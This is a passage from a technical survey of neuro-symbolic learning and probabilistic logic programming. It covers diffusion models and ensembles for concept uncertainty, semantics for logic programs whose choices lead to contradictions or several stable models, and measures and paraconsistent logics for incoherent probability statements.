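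BEARS (Marconato et al., 2024) trains several independent networks and rewards them for interpreting the concepts differently. If each network predicts the labels correctly, so does their average. The average is uncertain about concepts on which the networks disagree, such as pedestrians and red lights, and stays confident about the others. According to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, five to ten networks are enough in practice. *Neuro-symbolic learning over OWL 2 DL via consequence-based compilation to differentiable circuits* (2026) describes a more compact mixture, in which several sets of outputs share one network. Swapping the sets does not change the main part of the loss, so the method needs an extra term to make them differ.

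Probabilistic circuits generalise mixtures by nesting weighted sums and products. They can give exact answers, but only if the program can be compiled into a logical circuit that divides up the concepts in a compatible way, which may be impossible for large programs. Models that predict one concept after another don't restrict the form of the distribution in this way, but summing their probabilities over all the worlds that fit a label is hard in general.

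### Neurosymbolic diffusion models

*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini et al., 2025) assumes independence only within small steps. All concepts start masked, with their values unknown, and the network reveals them gradually. For XOR with two different digits, the process could run as follows.

1. Mask both digits.
2. Reveal the first digit as 0 or 1, each with probability 0.5.
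3. Give the network the images and the revealed digit, and have it predict the opposite value for the second.

Revealing one digit at a time produces "0 and 1" and "1 and 0" with probability 0.5 each. At every step the network treats the masked concepts as independent, so the usual inference methods still apply. If it revealed both digits in one step, it would also produce the forbidden combinations. Exact sampling therefore takes one step per concept, although the largest experiment used 20 steps for 900 concepts.

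Since the training data contain no concepts, the model samples several worlds for each input and tends to keep the one that best fits the label. It then masks part of this world and learns to restore it. Two further loss terms reward correct labels and a wide spread of worlds. The model predicts the label that occurs most often among several samples.

The diffusion model performed much like the other methods on digit sums, where it has no dependence to exploit. On sums of two 15-digit numbers, it was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the best approximate independent method and 79.0% for the best exact one. The difference was much larger in a route-planning task, where the network estimates the cost of crossing each square of a map and a standard algorithm finds the cheapest path. On maps of 30 by 30 squares, the diffusion model found a cheapest path in 97.4% of cases, compared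 with 80.9% for the best independent method with the same five cost levels and 93.7% for a method that predicts costs on a continuous scale.

Van Krieken and colleagues also tested three tasks with reasoning shortcuts. Two are versions of digit addition in which the labels do not determine the digits. In the third, a model predicts from dashcam images which actions a car may take. The F1 score is an average over the concepts.

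| Method | Half: concept accuracy | Half: calibration error | Even-Odd: concept accuracy | Even-Odd: calibration error | Driving: concept F1 | Driving: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 42.8% | 69.4 | 0.4% | 81.0 | 0.104 | 38.9 |
| BEARS with DeepProbLog | 43.3% | 36.8 | 0.5% | 28.8 | 0.193 | 16.0 |
| Diffusion model | 71.2% | 4.6 | 20.3% | 2.6 | 0.185 | 18.9 |

Calibration is the better measure for both digit tasks. Their labels fit several readings of the digits, so concept accuracy depends partly on which reading the model happens to learn. The diffusion model's low calibration errors on these tasks come from a version that measures the spread only over worlds that fit the label, which was feasible because the tasks are small enough to list those worlds. A version that needs less computation had calibration errors of 37.9 and 20.9. On the driving task, BEARS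 was slightly better at both concept recognition and calibration. Good calibration also did not ensure correct answers on unfamiliar inputs. The diffusion model got almost every label wrong for new combinations of digits in the Even-Odd task.

Each training run took one to 17 hours on an older consumer graphics card, and repeating all the experiments would take about 600 hours on such cards. BEARS trains an ensemble instead of a single model. The diffusion model can handle large problems only if the program compiles into an efficient circuit or the label splits into parts that can be checked separately, like the squares of a route.

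### Independence in late 2026

Marra and colleagues, reporting on discussions at a workshop in October 2026, list "symbolic concepts must be independent" among the field's misconceptions. They describe independence as a modelling choice and consider the results about uncertainty and shortcuts relevant only to models that assume it. As alternatives, they mention neural versions of Markov logic, in which concepts can depend on one another directly.

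The independence assumption remains common. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) describes training independent concepts with the semantic loss as standard practice, and *DPNL* (2026), which presents a new inference algorithm, assumes independence for each input. Inference is difficult even with this assumption. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) notes that there are 9^81 ways to fill a Sudoku grid and that existing exact compilers cannot produce a manageable circuit for the puzzle's rules.

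Many systems therefore add a second independence assumption, between the parts of a rule. They multiply the probabilities of the parts, which can give a wrong answer when the parts share a concept, such as "if rain then wet" and "if wet then slippery" in the section on Markov logic. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* preserves these dependencies by representing each part of a rule as a chain of small matrices, multiplying the chains and compressing the results. Its estimates were orders of magnitude more accurate than earlier approximate methods' estimates, and networks learned better on tasks whose rules were closely connected.

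## Logic programs whose choices lead to contradictions

In the probabilistic logic programs described earlier, the rules give each total choice of the independent facts exactly one world. With other rules, a total choice can have no world or several. Systems differ in how they handle the probability of such a choice.

Suppose Alice and Bob share a bicycle. The program has two independent facts and a constraint:

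- a, "Alice takes the bicycle", with probability 0.4
- b, "Bob takes the bicycle", with probability 0.5
- a and b may not both be true

| Total choice | Probability | Worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | none |
| a only | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | one |
| b only | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | one |
| Neither | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | one |

The two probabilities are compatible with the constraint, since they add up to less than 1. The contradiction arises only because the program also treats a and b as independent, which gives the forbidden combination a probability of 0.2.

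### Why ProbLog needs one world per choice

ProbLog adds up the probabilities of the total choices in which a query is true, so every total choice must make the query either true or false. Totis, De Raedt and Kimmig (2023) explain in *SMProbLog* that ProbLog and similar languages therefore accept only programs in which every total choice has a two-valued well-founded model. We build this model by repeatedly marking sentences true if the rules derive them and false if the rules can no longer derive them. The model is two-valued if every sentence ends up marked.

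This always works if no cycle in the rules contains "not". It fails for the pair "a if not b" and "b if not a", because we cannot mark either sentence until we have marked the other.

Answer set programming, a kind of logic programming used for scheduling and similar problems, handles such rules with stable models. To test whether a set of atomic sentences is a stable model, we suppose that exactly these sentences are true and take three steps.

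1. Delete every rule with a condition "not x" where x is in the set.
2. Remove the "not" conditions from the remaining rules.
3. Derive everything that follows. The set is a stable model if the result is the same set.

For the set containing only a, the first step deletes "b if not a" and the second turns "a if not b" into the fact a, so the set is stable. The set containing only b is also stable, so these rules have two worlds.

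The barber paradox shows how a program can have no stable model. A barber shaves exactly those villagers who do not shave themselves. If Bob is both the barber and a villager, grounding produces the rule "Bob shaves Bob if not Bob shaves Bob". If we assume that he shaves himself, the rule doesn't apply, so we can't derive that he does. If we assume that he doesn't, the rule applies and we derive that he does. In Totis and colleagues' version, "Bob is the barber" and "Bob is a villager" each have probability 0.5, so the contradiction has probability 0.25.

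The same device can express the bicycle constraint. The rule "clash if a and b and not clash" rules out every stable model when a and b are both true, and has no effect otherwise. Longer cycles can rule out every stable model unintentionally. In another example from Totis and colleagues, vaccination is safe if we trust virologists and vaccination is not dangerous; the risk is reasonable if we trust newspapers and vaccination is not safe; and vaccination is dangerous if we trust Facebook and the risk is not reasonable. If we trust all three sources, which has probability 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.189, there is no stable model, because the cycle contains an odd number of "nots". In first-order ProbLog, an extension from 2010, uncertain facts switch whole first-order formulas on and off, so a choice can be contradictory without any cycle.

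If a program's well-founded model is two-valued, it is also the program's only stable model. *Weighted Rules under the Stable Model Semantics* (2026; originally 2016) uses this theorem to translate ProbLog programs into a language with weighted rules. But a program can have only one stable model even when its well-founded model is not two-valued. If we add "clash if a and not clash" to the pair of rules above, the only stable model is the one with b, but the well-founded model leaves all three sentences undefined. ProbLog's requirement therefore excludes some programs that have exactly one world per choice.

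### Rejecting the program

The strictest response to a contradictory choice is to give the whole program no meaning. Standard ProbLog and the credal semantics both do this. The credal semantics allows several stable models per choice but requires at least one. Thomas Lukasiewicz proposed it in 2005, and Cozman and Mauá named and analysed it in *On the Semantics and Complexity of Probabilistic Logic Programs* (2017).

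Cozman and Mauá argue that it may be wrong to give an answer for a contradictory program, and that users need a tool to check for contradictions. Rejecting a program can also help the programmer notice a false independence assumption. If 0.4 and 0.5 are how often each person really takes the bicycle, the programmer can replace the fact b with the rule "b if Bob wants to go out and not a", and add the fact "Bob wants to go out" with probability 5/6. Bob then takes the bicycle with probability 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5, and no choice leads to a contradiction.

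The drawback is that even a very unlikely contradiction prevents the program from answering any query. This would be true even if a and b each had probability 0.001, which would give the contradictory choice a probability of one in a million. Checking for contradictions is also computationally hard, because every total choice needs a stable model and deciding this for even one choice is NP-complete.

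### Discarding the choice and rescaling

A second response is to drop the contradictory choice and divide the other probabilities by their sum, 0.8. The language P-log (2009) rescales this way. This gives P(a) = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and P(b) = 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The two facts are no longer independent, since b has probability 0 if a is true and 0.5 if a is false.

Rescaling is the same as conditioning on the constraint, so it is correct when we have observed that the constraint holds. Suppose a and b are independent faults in a machine that stops if it has both. If the machine is still running, fault a does have probability 0.25.

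The argument against rescaling applies to constraints that describe how things work. Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2026), in *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge*, object that rescaling reasons against the causal direction, because a contradiction among the effects changes the probabilities of their causes. In the barber example, rescaling lowers the probability that Bob is a villager from 1/2 to 1/3, although we have only added a rule about shaving. Coelho, Dinis and colleagues (2025), in *An Algebraic Approach to Weighted Answer Set Programming*, give a more extreme case. A fact *a* has weight 0.3, and the rule "*b* if *a* and not *b*" makes every choice that includes *a* contradictory. The only stable model left has weight 0.7, and normalising raises this to 1, so *a* gets probability 0. Coelho and colleagues treat the numbers as weights that need not sum to 1, and normalise only when someone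 asks for probabilities.

### Reporting the lost probability

Totis and colleagues' system, smProbLog, keeps the original probabilities and reports the probability of a contradiction separately. For the bicycle, a is true with probability 0.2, false with probability 0.6 and "inconsistent" with probability 0.2. Azzolini, Bellodi and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Decision Theory Problems with Probabilistic Answer Set Programming*, do the same for programs whose other choices have several stable models. In one of their examples, the query's probability lies in the interval [0.30, 0.58]. Adding a constraint that makes a choice of probability 0.12 contradictory changes the interval to [0.18, 0.46], with 0.12 reported as inconsistent.

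Under this treatment, the amount of lost probability shows how serious the problem is, and a user can still get the rescaled answer by dividing 0.2 by 0.8. But smProbLog labels every sentence inconsistent in a contradictory choice, including sentences unrelated to the contradiction. An unrelated fact c with probability 0.5 is then true with probability only 0.4. In an example by Totis and colleagues, a burglary and an earthquake each have probability 0.5 and either sets off an alarm, but a badly written rule leads to a contradiction whenever the alarm sounds. The probability of a burglary is then 0, and the program is inconsistent with probability 0.75.

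Hadjichristodoulou and Warren's well-founded semantics (2012) keeps a contradiction from affecting unrelated sentences. It accepts models with undefined sentences and gives "undefined" a probability of its own. If we write the bicycle constraint as the "clash" rule, a keeps its probability of 0.4, b keeps 0.5, and only "clash" can be undefined, with probability 0.2. In the barber example, it still follows that the barber shaves the other villagers.

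Cozman and Mauá raise two objections to the well-founded semantics. First, it does not support reasoning by cases. Given "a if not b", "b if not a", "p if a" and "p if b", it leaves p undefined, although p is true in both stable models. Second, "undefined" is itself a kind of uncertainty, so it is unclear how someone who wants to know how likely a sentence is to be true should interpret a probability of 0.2 that it is undefined.

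### Repairing the choice

A repair is a largest possible subset of the facts that does not contradict the rules. When both facts are chosen, we can repair the choice by dropping either a or b. The probability of a is 0.2 if we count a only when every repair keeps it, and 0.4 if we count it when at least one repair does, so P(a) is in [0.2, 0.4]. Ceylan, Lukasiewicz and Peñaloza used repairs in 2016 for a probabilistic version of Datalog±, a family of rule languages for databases. Cozman and Mauá describe this approach as a way to give contradictory programs a meaning without a third truth value.

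Repairs leave unrelated facts unchanged. They also use more information than an interval that treats the lost 0.2 as unknown, which would put the probability that nobody takes the bicycle in [0.3, 0.5]. Repairs give exactly 0.3, because every repair of the contradictory choice keeps one of the two facts. Their weakness is the assumption that the facts are wrong and the rules are right. With the badly written alarm rule, a repair would drop the burglary and keep the rule. There can also be very many repairs, since 20 separate conflicts between pairs of facts produce more than a million.

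An author can also write the repair into the program. Let 0.4 and 0.5 be the probabilities that Alice and Bob want the bicycle, and use two rules:

- a if Alice wants the bicycle and not b
- b if Bob wants the bicycle and not a

If both people want it, there are two stable models, and each person gets it in one of them. No choice leads to a contradiction, and the credal semantics gives the same interval, [0.2, 0.4].

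In *Optimal Probabilistic Answer Set Programming*, Azzolini, Mazzotta and colleagues (2026) add weak constraints, which a stable model may violate for a penalty. For each total choice, only the stable models with the lowest penalty count. They suggest that weakening a hard constraint can make a contradictory program usable. In the original bicycle program, this removes the contradiction, but the constraint then has no effect. The total choice with both facts has only one stable model, so that model counts even though it violates the constraint, and Alice and Bob both take the bicycle with probability 0.2. A soft formula in a Markov logic network would move some of this probability to other worlds, but a weak constraint compares only the stable models of a single total choice. Weak constraints are more useful in the version with two rules, where a small penalty for b gives Alice priority when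 both want the bicycle, so P(a) is exactly 0.4 and P(b) is 0.3.

The following table compares the treatments of the original program, with c as an unrelated fact of probability 0.5.

| Treatment | P(a) | P(nobody takes it) | P(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the program | no answer | no answer | no answer |
| Discard and rescale | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Report the loss | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Well-founded semantics | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
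| Repair | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Weak constraint | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The right treatment depends on where the contradiction comes from. Rescaling suits a constraint that someone has observed to hold, and repair suits competing facts, such as two people's claims to one bicycle. If the rules may contain mistakes, reporting the loss is safer, because the other treatments that give an answer can hide those mistakes.

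### Choices with several worlds

A total choice can have several stable models. The credal semantics includes every distribution that gives each total choice its usual probability and divides that probability in any way among the choice's stable models. The lower probability of a query is therefore the total probability of the choices where the query is true in every stable model, and the upper probability is the total probability of the choices where it is true in at least one.

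Cozman and Mauá's best argument for this is a map-colouring program whose stable models are the ways to colour five connected points with three colours so that neighbours differ. One connection exists with probability 0.5, and two points have fixed colours. A third point is red in every valid colouring, so it is red with probability 1, while a fourth is yellow with a probability in [0, 0.5]. The program gives no basis for preferring one valid colouring to another, so assigning the fourth point a single probability would require an extra assumption.

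The resulting sets of distributions have a simple structure, which gives a direct formula for conditional probabilities, without the search that a general credal network needs:

lower P(A | B) = lower P(A and B) / (lower P(A and B) + upper P(not A and B)).

For the upper probability, we swap "lower" and "upper" throughout. In the two-rule bicycle program, if we learn that somebody took the bicycle, the probability that it was Alice is at least 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 0.29 and at most 0.4/(0.4 + 0.3) ≈ 0.57.

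P-log and smProbLog instead divide a choice's probability equally among its stable models, which gives P(a) = 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. Totis and colleagues justify this by maximum entropy. Rückschloß and Weitkämper show that an equal split can let later events change the probabilities of earlier ones. In their example, Anna hears the doorbell with probability 2/3 and Kilian with probability 3/4, and each answers the door if they hear the bell and the other does not answer. Anna then answers with probability 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12. Suppose two children are at the door, and if Anna answers, one of them eats a bar of chocolate. When both adults hear the bell, there are then three stable models instead of two, and Anna answers in two of them. Her probability of answering rises to 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2, although who eats the chocolate cannot affect who opens the door.

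They fix this by splitting the probability in stages that follow the causal order. The program first divides it between Anna and Kilian, then divides Anna's share between the children, which restores 5/12. Their method still requires every choice to have at least one stable model, so it does not handle choices that lead to contradictions.

Coelho and colleagues treat the split as an unknown and estimate it from data. In the bicycle example, P(a) = 0.2 + 0.2t, where t is the share of disputes that Alice wins. If she got the bicycle on 15 of the 20 days when both wanted it, t would be 0.75 and P(a) would be 0.35. This avoids an arbitrary assumption, but each choice with several stable models adds at least one unknown, and the data must show which model occurred.

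Weak constraints can narrow the probability interval without reducing it to a single probability. In an example by Azzolini, Mazzotta and colleagues, three reviewers accept an invitation with probabilities 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and weak constraints express a preference for having two papers reviewed and the work shared evenly. The query is whether some reviewer gets fewer than two papers. If all three accept, which has probability 0.336, the query is true in every best assignment. If exactly two accept, which has probability 0.452, they may read one paper each or two each, and both options satisfy the constraints equally well. If only one accepts, that person reads both papers, so the query is false. The query's probability therefore lies in the interval [0.336, 0.788].

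### The cost of inference

For programs without variables or cycles through "not", deciding whether a query's probability exceeds a given threshold is PP-complete, as it is for Bayesian networks. PP is the class of problems that can be solved by determining whether more than half of a computation's possible paths end in "yes". Allowing cycles through "not" under the credal semantics raises the complexity to PP^NP, because an algorithm must still count total choices but also solve an NP problem for each one to determine whether some stable model makes the query true. Azzolini, Mazzotta and colleagues prove that weak constraints do not raise the complexity of inference further.

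Weak constraints do make it harder to find the most probable total choice that makes some evidence true in at least one stable model. Deciding whether such a choice reaches a given probability is NP-complete without weak constraints, but the complexity rises to the class Σ₂ᵖ with them. A computer could solve problems in this class by guessing an answer and checking it with a solver for NP problems. If the evidence must be true in every stable model, the problem is already at that level without weak constraints.

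Variables raise the complexity of inference even when nothing is contradictory. Cozman and Mauá prove that inference in acyclic programs is PP^NP-complete if the number of arguments of each relation is bounded, because checking whether a single long rule applies can itself be an NP problem. Without such a bound, grounding can produce exponentially many sentences, and inference is complete for PEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of PP. For programs that combine variables with cycles through "not", the complexity under the credal semantics can reach PP^(NP^NP). It is lower under the well-founded semantics, because each choice has one well-founded model, which can be computed without searching for stable models.

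Azzolini, Bellodi and colleagues found that compiling a decision problem into a circuit was much faster than listing all the stable models. *Fast Inference for Probabilistic Answer Set Programs via the Residual Program* (2024) speeds up credal inference by using a reduced version of the program. In general, leaving out rules that seem irrelevant to a query is safe only if those rules cannot make a choice contradictory. When a system reports lost probability the way smProbLog does, a contradiction anywhere in the program can lower the probability of every query.

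## Probability statements that contradict one another

Suppose one forecaster says that P(rain) = 0.8 and another says that P(not rain) = 0.4. In any joint distribution these two probabilities sum to 1, but here they sum to 1.2, so the statements are incoherent. The linear programme for probability intervals then has no solution, so it cannot bound any query, even one unrelated to the weather. Most remedies use the distributions closest to the forecasters' statements. Others change the logic to allow both statements.

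### Paying 1.20 for a certain return of 1

Someone who treats the two numbers as fair prices will pay 0.80 for a bet that returns 1 if it rains and 0.40 for a bet that returns 1 if it does not. Exactly one of the bets pays out, so they have spent 1.20 on a certain return of 1. In general, if a person stakes s_j on sentence j at price q_j, with a negative stake for a bet they sell, their payoff in world w is

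payoff(w) = sum over all bets j of s_j × (t_j − q_j),

where t_j is 1 if sentence j is true in w and 0 otherwise. A Dutch book exists if some choice of stakes makes the payoff negative in every world.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses this formula to search for Dutch books in the probabilities that language models state. The tests check whether a model assigns the same probability to different descriptions of one event, whether it ever assigns an event a higher probability than a broader event that includes it, and whether its probabilities add up where they must. The two forecasters would fail the last test. The paper considers only whether a Dutch book exists, not how large the loss is, because multiplying every stake by 1,000 also multiplies the loss by 1,000.

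Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, sets a stricter condition for incoherence, that the bets must lose under every interpretation of the words in them. Paying different prices for bets on "the glass contains water" and "the glass contains H2O" is therefore not incoherent, since "water" and "H2O" could have meant different things. A test that compares descriptions of one event would count this difference in price as a failure.

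*A Dutch Book theorem for partial subjective probability* (2014) also describes a weak Dutch book, a set of bets that can never gain and loses in at least one world. For example, someone who pays 1 for a bet on "if rain then wet" breaks even at best and loses the stake if it rains and the ground stays dry. Avoiding weak Dutch books therefore requires a positive distribution, which is not needed to avoid ordinary ones.

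### The smallest change that restores coherence

An inconsistency measure quantifies how incoherent a set of statements is. One natural choice is the smallest change to the stated probabilities that makes them coherent. A probability of 0.4 for "not rain" corresponds to 0.6 for "rain", so if the repaired probability of rain is x, the forecasters' numbers change by |x − 0.8| and |x − 0.6|.

The result depends on how we combine the two changes. Their sum is smallest, at 0.2, for every x from 0.6 to 0.8, so minimising it allows any repair in that range, including those that change only one forecaster's probability. Least squares gives only x = 0.7, which changes the pair to 0.7 and 0.3. Minimising the larger of the two changes also gives x = 0.7, where both changes are 0.1. None of these methods accounts for which forecaster has the better record unless the user adds weights.

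Matthias Thimm's first inconsistency measure, from 2009, is the smallest total change to the stated probabilities that makes them consistent, as *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* (2012) explains. *An Approach to Inconsistency-Tolerant Reasoning About Probability Based on Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026), by Flaminio, Godo and colleagues, minimises the largest single change instead. In its example, P(p) = 1/2 and P(not p) = 1/3, which should sum to 1, become 7/12 and 5/12, a change of 1/12 each.

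Conditional statements are harder to repair. P(wet | rain) = q translates into P(rain and wet) = q × P(rain), and if q may change, this equation multiplies two unknowns. Nico Potyka's 2014 measures avoid this by keeping q fixed and measuring how far a distribution is from satisfying the equation. Suppose rain has probability 0.4 and two experts put P(wet | rain) at 0.9 and 0.5. Making them agree takes a total change of 0.4, but the total violation is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Disagreements about rare conditions therefore add little to the measure. If nobody has stated a probability for rain, a distribution in which it never rains satisfies both equations, and the measure is 0.

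### What a good measure should satisfy

Researchers judge these measures by postulates. A minimal conflict is an incoherent set of statements that becomes coherent if we remove any one of them.

- Consistency: the measure is 0 exactly when the statements are coherent.
- Monotonicity: adding a statement never lowers the measure.
- Super-additivity: two sets with no statement in common score at least as much together as the sum of their separate scores.
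- Independence: removing a statement that belongs to no minimal conflict leaves the measure unchanged.
- Penalty: removing a statement that belongs to a minimal conflict lowers the measure.
- Continuity: small changes to the stated probabilities change the measure only slightly.

*Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* states that the smallest total change satisfies all six properties. This cannot be right, because De Bona and Finger (2015) show in *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic* that three of them, consistency, independence and continuity, cannot all hold together.

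An inconsistency score cannot satisfy independence, continuity and consistency together, as a small example shows. Suppose P(rain) = 0.4, P(rain and wet) = 0.41 and P(rain and not wet) = 0.1. The only minimal conflict is between the first two statements, so by independence all three must score the same as those two alone. Now lower 0.41 gradually to 0.40. The first two statements become coherent, so their score falls to 0, and by continuity the score of all three must also fall to 0. But the three are still incoherent, since 0.40 + 0.10 is not 0.40, so consistency requires a score above 0.

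The smallest total change violates independence here because it is 0.11 for the three original statements but 0.01 without the third. De Bona and Finger conclude that minimal conflicts are unsuitable for analysing incoherent probabilities. They weaken independence by considering how a repair would change the statements.

Minimising the largest change has a different weakness. If two reports give probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4 for rain, the measure is 0.05. Adding two reports that give probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 for wet ground creates a second conflict but leaves the measure at 0.05, which violates the super-additivity and penalty properties.

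### Measures as guaranteed losses

We can use a Dutch book to measure the degree of incoherence if we limit the stakes. If each stake can be at most 1, the bookmaker can guarantee a win of at most 0.20 from someone who accepts the forecasters' prices, which equals the smallest total change. If instead the stakes can add up to at most 1, the bookmaker does best by staking 0.5 on each bet. The guaranteed win is then 0.10, which equals the smallest possible value of the largest single change.

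De Bona and Finger show that distance-based and Dutch-book measures coincide in this way. For unconditional statements, this follows from linear programming duality, which makes the minimum in one problem equal the maximum in a matching problem. In the three-statement example, the buyer pays 0.41 and 0.10 for bets on "rain and wet" and "rain and not wet" and sells a bet on rain for 0.40. The payouts always cancel, so the buyer loses 0.11, which equals the smallest total change.

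### Reasoning from the distributions that fit best

Potyka and Thimm (2015), in *Probabilistic Reasoning with Inconsistent Beliefs Using Inconsistency Measures*, leave the incoherent statements unchanged. They find all the distributions that come closest to satisfying the statements, then report the smallest and largest probability these distributions give the query.

Suppose we add P(wet | rain) = 0.75 to the forecasters' two statements and ask for the probability of wet ground.

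| What we minimise | P(rain) | P(wet) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of violations | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.45 to 0.85 |
| Sum of squared violations | 0.7 | 0.525 to 0.825 |
| Largest violation | 0.7 | 0.425 to 0.925 |

The interval in the last row is the widest because the conflict between the forecasters already forces a violation of 0.1. The conditional statement plays no part in that conflict, but it can now also be violated by up to 0.1 without increasing the largest violation.

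Flaminio and colleagues find the same problem in their system, which loosens every statement by the degree of inconsistency. They correct it by loosening only the statements in the worst conflict, then those in the next worst, and so on. In one example, reports give a first sentence probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, a second 0.6 and 0.8, and a third only 0.7. Uniform loosening leaves the first sentence in [0.3, 0.4] and the third in [0.6, 0.8]. The stepwise method gives 0.35 for the first and 0.7 for the other two. The stepwise method does not yet cover conditional statements.

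Minimising violations preserves much of ordinary inference. If the statements are coherent, the smallest violation is 0 and the bounds are the usual ones. Every answer comes from real joint distributions, so logical truths keep probability 1. If violations are measured by their sum or sum of squares, a conflict also has no effect on statements that share no atomic sentences with it. *Probabilistic Deduction* (2022) explains why this is desirable. If two rules give one sentence probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, and another gives an unrelated sentence probability 1, a user would still expect the answer 1 for the unrelated sentence. The paper suggests a similar optimisation and mentions reasoning from a largest coherent subset, which a later section covers.

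However, the conclusions may not include a probability that was originally stated. Least squares, for example, changes both the 0.8 for "rain" and the 0.4 for "not rain". New information can also overturn an answer, which never happens in Nilsson's logic as long as the statements stay coherent. In an example from Flaminio and colleagues, one report gives a sentence probability 0.4, and the answer becomes 0.35 when a second report gives it 0.3.

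The computation is not much harder than before. When the measure is the sum of the violations or the largest one, one linear programme finds its minimum, and two more find the ends of the interval over the distributions that achieve that minimum. When the violations are squared, the first step is a quadratic programme. The main difficulty is still the number of worlds, and finding the smallest violation is at least as hard as checking coherence.

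Flaminio and colleagues also try a logic in which "P(rain) = 0.8" is partly true when the actual probability is 0.7. A conclusion follows if, under every distribution, it is at least as true as the least true premise. In this logic, most incoherent statements no longer imply everything, but the logic is weak. "A" and "if A then B" together imply only that B is true to degree at least 0.5.

### Letting both statements stand

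Bueno-Soler and Carnielli (2016), in *Paraconsistent Probabilities*, keep both of the forecasters' numbers by changing the logic. In their logic, called Ci, a sentence and its negation can both be true, and a contradiction does not normally imply everything. Their rules for probability look familiar. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, logical truths have probability 1, and sentences that imply everything have probability 0. If A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). Finally, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). The difference is that "implies" and "logical truth" now refer to Ci. Since "rain or not rain" is still a logical truth,

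P(rain and not rain) = P(rain) + P(not rain) − 1 = 0.2.

"Rain" alone is then true with probability 0.6, "not rain" alone with probability 0.2, and both with probability 0.2. The probabilities of "rain" and "not rain" can add up to more than 1 but not less, so forecasts of 0.5 and 0.3 would still be incoherent.

*Probabilities with Gaps and Gluts* (Klein, Majer and Rafiee Rad, 2020) allows both cases. It uses Belnap–Dunn logic, where a sentence can be true, false, both or neither, depending on whether there is evidence for it and whether there is evidence against it. It keeps the rules about the range from 0 to 1, implication and "or", but drops the one about logical truths. Giving every sentence probability 0.5 satisfies all its rules.

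In their system, the forecasters' numbers are consistent with any probability of conflicting evidence from 0.2 to 0.4. If that probability is c, the probability of evidence only for rain is 0.8 − c, the probability of evidence only against it is 0.4 − c, and the probability of no evidence either way is c − 0.2. None of these can be negative, which limits c to that range.

Klein and colleagues prove that every probability assignment that follows their rules comes from an ordinary joint distribution over 4^n worlds instead of 2^n, because each of the n atomic sentences has one of the four values. Some sets of statements are therefore still incoherent, such as P(rain) = 0.4 with P(rain and wet) = 0.5, or two different probabilities for the same sentence. If the second forecaster had said "P(rain) = 0.6" instead of "P(not rain) = 0.4", the two forecasts would be inconsistent in both logics. Measures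 based on the smallest change treat the two wordings alike.

Earlier four-valued systems implicitly assumed independence. J. Michael Dunn's 2010 version computed the probability of "A and B" from the separate values of A and B. For sentences without gaps or conflicts, this meant multiplying their probabilities, so learning that one sentence was true could never change the probability of another. Klein and colleagues removed this rule so that conditioning would have an effect.

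### Conditioning when both can be true

Bueno-Soler and Carnielli keep the usual ratio for conditional probability, but have to correct the formula that splits a probability into cases:

P(wet) = P(wet and rain) + P(wet and not rain) − P(wet and rain and not rain).

Suppose these three terms are 0.55, 0.15 and 0.10, so P(wet) = 0.60. After we learn that the ground is wet, "rain" has probability 0.55/0.60 = 0.92 and "not rain" has probability 0.15/0.60 = 0.25. The probability that both are true falls from 0.20 to 0.17, so ordinary evidence can reduce a contradiction without removing it.

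We can also condition on the contradiction. P(wet | rain and not rain) is 0.10/0.20 = 0.5, whereas in classical logic it is 0/0. Ci also has an operator that marks a sentence as consistent. A contradiction involving a marked sentence still has probability 0, so conditioning on it gives 0/0.

In the four-valued system, learning that there is evidence for rain leaves open whether there is also evidence against it. Klein and colleagues therefore define several kinds of update. The table uses c = 0.3, so before any update the probability is 0.5 that there is evidence only for rain, 0.1 that there is evidence only against it, and 0.1 that there is neither.

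| What we learn | P(rain) afterwards | P(not rain) afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for rain exists | 1 | 0.375 |
| No evidence for rain exists | 0 | 0.5 |
| Evidence for rain and none against | 1 | 0 |
| Evidence both for and against | 1 | 1 |
| No evidence either way | 0 | 0 |

Each of the last three updates combines two simpler ones, which can be applied in either order with the same result. The order of updates can matter when someone learns only a new probability between 0 and 1, as it can in classical probability.

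Work on both approaches continues. In *Two-layered logics for probabilities and belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic*, Bílková, Frittella and colleagues (2024) develop logics for reasoning about four-valued probabilities. Carnielli and Bueno-Soler (2024) apply their approach to the confirmation of hypotheses by evidence in *Where the Truth Lies*. Flaminio and colleagues outline a system for a close relative of Ci, but do not know whether their usual method of proving completeness will work for it.

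### Who pays out on both bets?

If a sentence and its negation can both be true, a buyer who spends 1.20 on the two bets is no longer certain to lose money. If both are true, both bets pay and the buyer receives 2. Bueno-Soler and Carnielli rely on a 2001 theorem by J. B. Paris, which extends the Dutch book result to logics where "and" and "or" behave as usual. A person whose prices break the rules for Ci can still face a sure loss. Childers, Majer and Milne prove a similar theorem for four-valued logic in *The (Relevant) Logic of Scientific Discovery* (2021).

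These theorems assume that a bookmaker would pay out on both bets. If the weather settles the bets, exactly one of them pays, and the buyer loses 0.20 as before. The prices make more sense if evidence settles the bets, for example if one pays when a weather station records rain and the other when a second station records none. Childers and colleagues have a similar case in mind, in which the probabilities are frequencies from two independent sources. But 0.8 and 0.4 are then ordinary probabilities of two different events, and someone who wants to know how likely rain is must still decide how far to trust each station.

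## Conditioning on events of probability zero

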